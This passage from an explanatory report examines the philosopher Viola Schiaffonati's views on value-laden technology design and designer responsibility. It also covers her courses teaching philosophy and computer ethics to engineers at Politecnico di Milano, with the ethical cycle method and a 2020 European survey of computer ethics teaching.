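The demand for debate matters because value sensitive design faces a more basic criticism. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) describes research on how to build AI systems that reflect "given ethical and/or political commitments". The paper traces this approach to an engineering culture that treats ethics as a matter of "techno-fixes", with no community effort to decide what the systems should be for. A team that took its values from a company's management and implemented them perfectly would fit this description. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to Schiaffonati, since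 she wants the public to discuss the values themselves, and in her IWM essay she denies that good design can solve every problem with AI. But the less she says about how the discussion would work, the more designers will have to rely on values given to them by someone else.

### What she has said about AI risk

She comments most directly on the wider debate about AI in the IWM essay. She complains that people who either fear catastrophe or expect AI to solve everything dominate the debate, and calls the politics of AI design "a more concrete and urgent risk". One of her examples is social networks' recommender systems, which affect both individuals and society. She adds that design is not necessarily the only or the most important problem, so she is claiming that it deserves more attention now and doesn't deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. She offers little argument for the comparison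 beyond her examples.

Her views on generative AI are harder to establish. An interview from the 2023 Trieste Next festival is titled *Non siamo ancora pronti per ChatGPT* ("We are not yet ready for ChatGPT"), but SISSA, the research institute that organised it, may have written the headline. In June 2024 she lectured in Vienna on the philosophy of artificial systems and, according to the abstract, TU Wien CAIML's *The New Sciences of the Artificial and Why we Need Philosophy*, she thinks the field still lacks a comprehensive study of its foundations. CAIML's announcement *Book Presentation* lists her among the speakers at the Milan launch of an Italian textbook on digital humanism in May 2026, and still names her as director of the national laboratory on informatics and society. It does not record what she argued there.

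### Responsibility for effects nobody foresaw

A technology can have bad effects even when it comes from good values and a fair public debate. Schiaffonati says that designers cannot simply "inscribe" a desired morality into an artifact, and gives energy-saving light bulbs and the smart showerhead as examples of unexpected mediation. She doesn't explain the examples, but presumably people leave efficient bulbs on for longer, and they may take longer showers with the showerhead, which would reduce the promised saving of half the water.

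She therefore asks designers to anticipate how their technology will shape people's behaviour. But she and Amigoni argue elsewhere that anticipation is often not enough for autonomous robots. If designers were responsible only for what they could foresee, they would be least responsible for the technologies they understood least, and a company could reduce its obligations by not looking for problems.

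A more workable standard would hold designers responsible for how thoroughly they look for unintended effects. The showerhead's maker may be blameless for failing to predict longer showers, but not for selling a million units without measuring water use in real homes. This standard fits Schiaffonati's case for explorative experiments and gradual introduction. Good intentions would not be enough, since designers would also have to watch what happens and remain able to change the product.

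Unintended effects are also different from unforeseeable ones, though her essay tends to treat them as the same. The makers of the tomato harvester could hardly have predicted everything it would do to Californian farming, but they could have predicted that some workers would lose their jobs, because the machine was built to do work that people did by hand. Active responsibility covers an effect like this even if nobody intended it.

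Even careful designers will miss some harms, so passive responsibility is still necessary. A person injured by a robot needs treatment and compensation, however conscientiously the engineers worked. Schiaffonati calls the move towards active responsibility a "paradigm shift", which could suggest that passive responsibility matters less. A company could use that reading to answer an injured person's claim by describing how well it designed the robot.

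The word "designers" also covers people with very different amounts of power. Schiaffonati writes in the essay that "designing is power", but an individual engineer often has little of it. A programmer working on SABRE could have objected to the preference for American Airlines flights, but the airline was in a much better position to remove it.

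## How does she teach ethics to engineers, and what is known about the results?

People had to notice the bias in SABRE's suggestions before they could object to it. Schiaffonati thinks engineers need training to notice such things, and that ethics alone is not enough. She argues this in "Future Reflective Practitioners", her chapter in Michelfelder, McCarthy and Goldberg's *Philosophy and Engineering* (2013). The chapter draws on eight years of teaching philosophy to computer engineers at Politecnico di Milano.

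### Why philosophy as well as ethics?

Before designing the course, Schiaffonati and her colleagues talked at length with leading instructors at the university and concluded that engineering students were good at learning and manipulating technical concepts but extremely weak at criticising them. She admits this was not a rigorous survey. Many faculty were sceptical about teaching philosophy to engineers, and Politecnico offered it only as an elective in the last year of a few master's programmes.

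Schiaffonati uses "reflective practitioner" to mean an engineer who can judge the consequences of a design choice from more than a technical point of view. She also uses "responsibility" broadly, to cover specific design decisions as well as moral attitudes. On this view, engineers who trust a simulation without asking what makes it reliable are failing in their responsibility, even if nobody would call their mistake a moral one.

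The course therefore started from ideas that students thought they already understood. Many of those trained in AI assumed that the brain is a kind of computer. Schiaffonati had them work out what that claim means and what would make it true, which requires saying what a computer is. In another part of the course, students designed formal descriptions of an organisation for use in software. To describe a company's staff, they had to classify managers and researchers as kinds of person and define what it means for two people to cooperate. She argues that software built without this analysis is less robust and harder to reuse.

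The ethics classes worked in the same way. Before students debated whether anyone should own software, they examined which aspects of it a person could own. Someone might own the code, for example, without owning the method it carries out. This example illustrates her argument best, because people who disagree about ownership may be thinking of different aspects of the software. Her argument is weaker for other parts of the course. She taught the Scientific Revolution in some detail so that students would see that scientific concepts change and are open to criticism. That is a good reason to study history, but understanding how science changes is very different from acting responsibly at work, and she offers little evidence that students connect the two.

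### The Computer Ethics course

Schiaffonati has taught a separate master's course called Computer Ethics since 2016. Computer ethics is the study of moral problems that computing creates, worsens or changes, and of policies for its ethical use. In her April 2024 CV, she reported 209 students in the course for 2023/24, nearly twice as many as in any of her other courses.

In her undated programme, *Computer Ethics*, Schiaffonati starts with the responsibility of engineers and then covers normative ethics, the study of how people ought to act. Students next study the professional codes of the ACM, an association of computing professionals, and the IEEE. Then they cover ethical questions in design, followed by privacy and surveillance, digital intellectual property, and "digital order", which includes censorship and security online. The course ends with the ethical cycle, a method for working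 through moral problems.

Half of the course's 24 sessions centred on the students' own work, according to a Politecnico di Milano timetable whose dates fit autumn 2019. In those sessions, Schiaffonati explained how to write and present a paper, supervised the students' work and heard their presentations. She lectured in ten others, and guests spoke in the remaining two, one of them on automated vehicles with adjustable ethical settings. The readings included Moor's and Winner's papers, an essay by the programmer Richard Stallman on why software should be free, and *The Circle*, Dave Eggers's novel about a powerful internet company.

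Half the mark comes from a written paper or presentation, and half from an oral discussion of the course topics. This suits the course's aims, which include analysing realistic cases and improving critical writing, but it takes a lot of time. With 209 students, six presentation sessions would each have about 35 students, so presumably most now write papers or present in groups.

### The ethical cycle, step by step

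In her 2019 slides, *Normative Ethics*, Schiaffonati describes ethics as "a process for searching for the right kind of morality". The ethical cycle divides that process into five steps. Van de Poel and Royakkers developed it in *The Ethical Cycle* (2007), mainly for teaching, because students tended to state an opinion without justifying it or to ignore relevant features of a case. The paper compares moral problems to design problems, which people come to understand better while trying to solve them. Students can therefore return to an earlier step when they learn something new.

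Their main example, taken from an engineering ethics textbook, is about an engineer called David who must recommend one of two junctions for new traffic lights. Lights at the city junction would prevent more deaths and injuries in total, but the rural junction is more dangerous for each vehicle.

David first states the problem, whose problem it is and what makes it a moral one. Van de Poel and Royakkers report that many engineering students see no moral problem and simply choose the city, where the lights would save more lives. Considering people's rights may help these students see that fairness is at stake as well as safety.

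Next, David lists the people affected, the relevant values and the facts. Drivers want safety and taxpayers want low costs, but some drivers use only one of the junctions. Some facts are uncertain, such as whether the average effect of traffic lights elsewhere will hold at these two junctions. David can therefore make his conclusion conditional, choosing the city if one assumption is true and the countryside if it is false.

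The third step is to look for more options. The philosopher Caroline Whitbeck suggested putting traffic signs at both junctions, and people who live nearby may have other ideas. Van de Poel and Royakkers give a larger example from the Netherlands, where a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953. The government planned to close off the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet, but environmentalists and fishermen objected. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would normally stay open and close only when a flood threatened. The waterways authority first dismissed the idea as technically unfeasible but later built the barrier, which cost much more than the original plan.

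David then judges the options by several ethical theories and by his own intuition. A utilitarian comparison of total benefits and costs favours the city under all three pricing schemes in the case. Under one of them, lights in the city bring a net benefit of $15,400, while lights at the rural junction bring a net loss of $21,720. Fairness seems to favour the rural junction, where the risk of a death is about 4.6 in ten million per vehicle, twice the risk in the city.

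Since these judgements conflict, David has to consider how strong each one is. The utilitarian result is robust, because the city is the better choice under any scheme that counts deaths and injuries as bad. The fairness result is less secure, because the same people may drive through the city junction more often and so face a higher yearly risk there. Fairness might also require only a minimum level of safety, and if both junctions already meet it, David can choose the city with a clear conscience.

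Van de Poel and Royakkers say that bringing in ethical theories stops people from picking whichever principle fits their first opinion. But they also allow people to look for a different theory that still supports that opinion, so a determined student could finish the cycle with the view they started with. The student would at least have had to give reasons, which a teacher or colleague could challenge.

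The cycle also concentrates on what one person should conclude. Van de Poel and Royakkers recognise that the people affected may not accept David's conclusion, and that the choice may belong to the council because it is spending public money. Schiaffonati's call for public debate about the values in technology raises the same difficulty. A student who has learned the cycle still needs to know when to hand a decision to someone else.

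### Her other teaching

The table shows the other taught courses for which Schiaffonati gives recent figures, leaving out two general courses for doctoral students.

| Course | Taught with or for | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical Issues of Computer Science | Master's students in computer science and engineering | 114 (2023/24) |
| Bioethics | A medicine and biomedical engineering programme shared with Humanitas University | 80 (2022/23) |
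| Ethics Seminar | A cyber risk programme shared with Bocconi University | 43 (2023/24) |
| Power Systems: Ethical Issues and Social Implications | Samuele Grillo, an engineer | 38 (2023/24) |
| Ethics of Science and Technology | Doctoral students in the IDEA League | 24 (2020/21) |

Schiaffonati's course *Philosophical Issues of Computer Science* seems to be the successor to the one in the 2013 chapter. She asks each student to write an original paper on a topic such as experiments with robots or whether machines can think, and supervises it to the standard of a scientific publication. The course on power systems, which began in 2021, ties ethics most closely to one branch of engineering. Schiaffonati called it a "course experimentation" in the title of a 2023 talk in Karlsruhe.

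She also made an online course on the ethics of AI in 2021 and another on academic integrity in 2023. In 2017 she co-founded META, the university's social sciences and humanities group. In 2021 and 2022 she belonged to a European Commission expert group on AI and data in teaching. The Commission's 2022 ethical guidelines on that subject are for educators who use AI in their teaching, not for teaching ethics to engineers.

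### What European universities taught in 2020

Schiaffonati's courses are unusually extensive compared with those in a survey she co-authored for Ethics4EU, an EU-funded project to develop teaching materials on computer ethics (Stavrakakis, Gordon and colleagues, 2021, *The teaching of computer ethics on computer science and related degree programmes*). In January 2020 the project sent a questionnaire to 152 universities in 30 European countries, and 61 in 23 countries replied. Of these, 39 taught computer ethics to computing students and 22 did not.

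The 22 universities mostly cited practical difficulties. Nearly three quarters said they lacked time, the same share said they had no staff available, and half said their staff lacked expertise. Only 14% agreed that ethics wasn't that important. A few respondents opposed teaching it, arguing that employers don't ask for it or that students should already have learned ethics at home and at school. Nine of the 22 planned to introduce ethics teaching and nine did not.

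Computer ethics was taught at 18 of 19 technical universities but only 21 of 42 general ones. This is surprising, since general universities are more likely to have a philosophy department. They may have relied too much on that department. One respondent whose university didn't teach computer ethics said students could take an ethics module in another faculty.

Of the 39 universities that taught the subject, 26 gave it ten hours or less per semester, and only seven gave it more than 20. Schiaffonati's course has 24 sessions, which would probably put it in the latter group. At 72% of the universities, at least some of the teachers had a background in computer science, compared with 44% for ethics, 31% for philosophy and 23% for law. Only six respondents said without qualification that their university taught enough ethics.

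These figures are better evidence of the obstacles than of how common the teaching was. Universities that cared about ethics were probably more likely to reply, so the true share that taught it may have been lower. One person answered for each university and could easily have overlooked an hour of ethics in a colleague's course. More replies came from Italy than from any other country, including seven of the 22 from universities that taught no computer ethics. Stavrakakis and colleagues repeated the analysis without individual replies, and then without pairs and trios of the Italian ones, and the trends stayed the same. A few replies therefore probably did not produce the results, but this check cannot correct for the universities that never answered. The survey predates the spread of generative AI, so current teaching may be quite different.

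### Standalone or embedded?

Universities can teach ethics in a separate course (standalone teaching) or within technical courses (embedded teaching). In the survey, 15 universities used only standalone teaching, 11 used only embedded teaching, and 13 used both.

The main objection to standalone courses is that computing departments often leave them to philosophers or social scientists, who may teach them with little technical context. Students who encounter ethics only in a separate course may also learn to see it as outside their own field. Stavrakakis and colleagues cite a 2019 argument by Barbara Grosz and others for teaching ethics throughout the computing curriculum. Grosz and her co-authors want students to identify harms from the design stage onwards, and to ask whether they should build something as well as whether they can.

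Embedded teaching requires many technical teachers to find time for ethics and learn how to teach it, and the survey found shortages of both time and expertise. It also leaves less room for sustained argument. A student could discuss the privacy of medical records in an hour of a database course, but could hardly learn ethical theories, work through the whole ethical cycle and defend a paper in that time.

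Schiaffonati has favoured using both. In her 2013 chapter, she planned to keep the philosophy courses at the end of the degree, when students could re-examine what they had already learned, and to add philosophical questions and methods to engineering courses from the first year. The power systems course is somewhere in between, because it is a separate ethics course but covers only one technical field.

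In March 2024 she discussed the subject on an online panel with Rodrigo Ferreira, Bobby Schnabel and Dympna O'Sullivan, one of her co-authors on the survey. The panel's abstract, published in TU Wien's *Educating future computer professionals to ethical and social impacts of digital technologies* (2024), emphasises the lasting effects of design choices and the need to work with people from other disciplines. The panellists planned to compare the strengths and weaknesses of existing approaches, but the abstract contains no preference between standalone and embedded teaching.

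### Does the teaching work?

Schiaffonati wrote in the 2013 chapter that nobody had evaluated her philosophy course quantitatively. About 60 students took it each year. They gave it very high overall marks on the university's evaluation form and told her they valued the topics and the chance to improve their critical abilities. She also judged that most of their final papers applied philosophical analysis successfully to engineering problems.

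This is good evidence that students liked the course and could do the work, but weak evidence that the course changed them, because there was no comparison group and Schiaffonati assessed the papers herself. She also pointed out that electives attract highly motivated students, who generally do better than others anyway.

The effect of the Computer Ethics course is unknown. Its programme includes no results, and her publication list up to March 2024 includes no evaluation of it. With 209 students, the course reaches many future engineers, but enrolment doesn't show whether their judgement improves.

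Research on other courses is somewhat encouraging. Stavrakakis and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Lester and Dalat-Ward combined case studies with structured discussion and role-playing. Compared with traditional lectures, this was an efficient way to achieve the learning outcomes, and students became more confident, better at critical thinking and more open to other people's views. The teachers needed a lot of preparation time, which may help explain why only 13% of the universities in the European survey that taught computer ethics used role-playing regularly.

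In a 2014 study by Kortsarts and Fischbach, students learned the ACM code and then wrote and analysed their own cases. More than two thirds said that computer ethics was important and would influence their future decisions. Students' predictions about themselves are weak evidence, especially when their teachers ask for them. A 2016 study found that students who learned programming together with ethics did better in their first year of computer science, but this result concerns their academic success rather than their ethics.

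None of these results shows what graduates did when a manager asked them to build something harmful. In a 2018 review of engineering ethics teaching in the United States, Hess and Fore found that aims, methods and assessment varied so much that they urged teachers to define their goals more clearly and provide evidence of meeting them.

Schiaffonati proposed a way to get better evidence about her teaching. Politecnico could make the philosophy course compulsory in some tracks of the master's programme and then compare those students' careers with those of students in other tracks. This would reduce the bias from motivated volunteers. But students choose their tracks, and those who specialise in security may have different careers from those who specialise in graphics, whether or not they study philosophy. Career success is also a poor measure of responsibility, since an engineer who refuses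 to hide a bias may lose a promotion for it.

A more direct test would give both groups an ordinary design task that contained an ethical problem, such as a booking system whose specification subtly favoured one airline, without telling them that it tested ethics. Teachers could then see who noticed the problem and who raised it. Ideally, the test would take place some years after the course ended.
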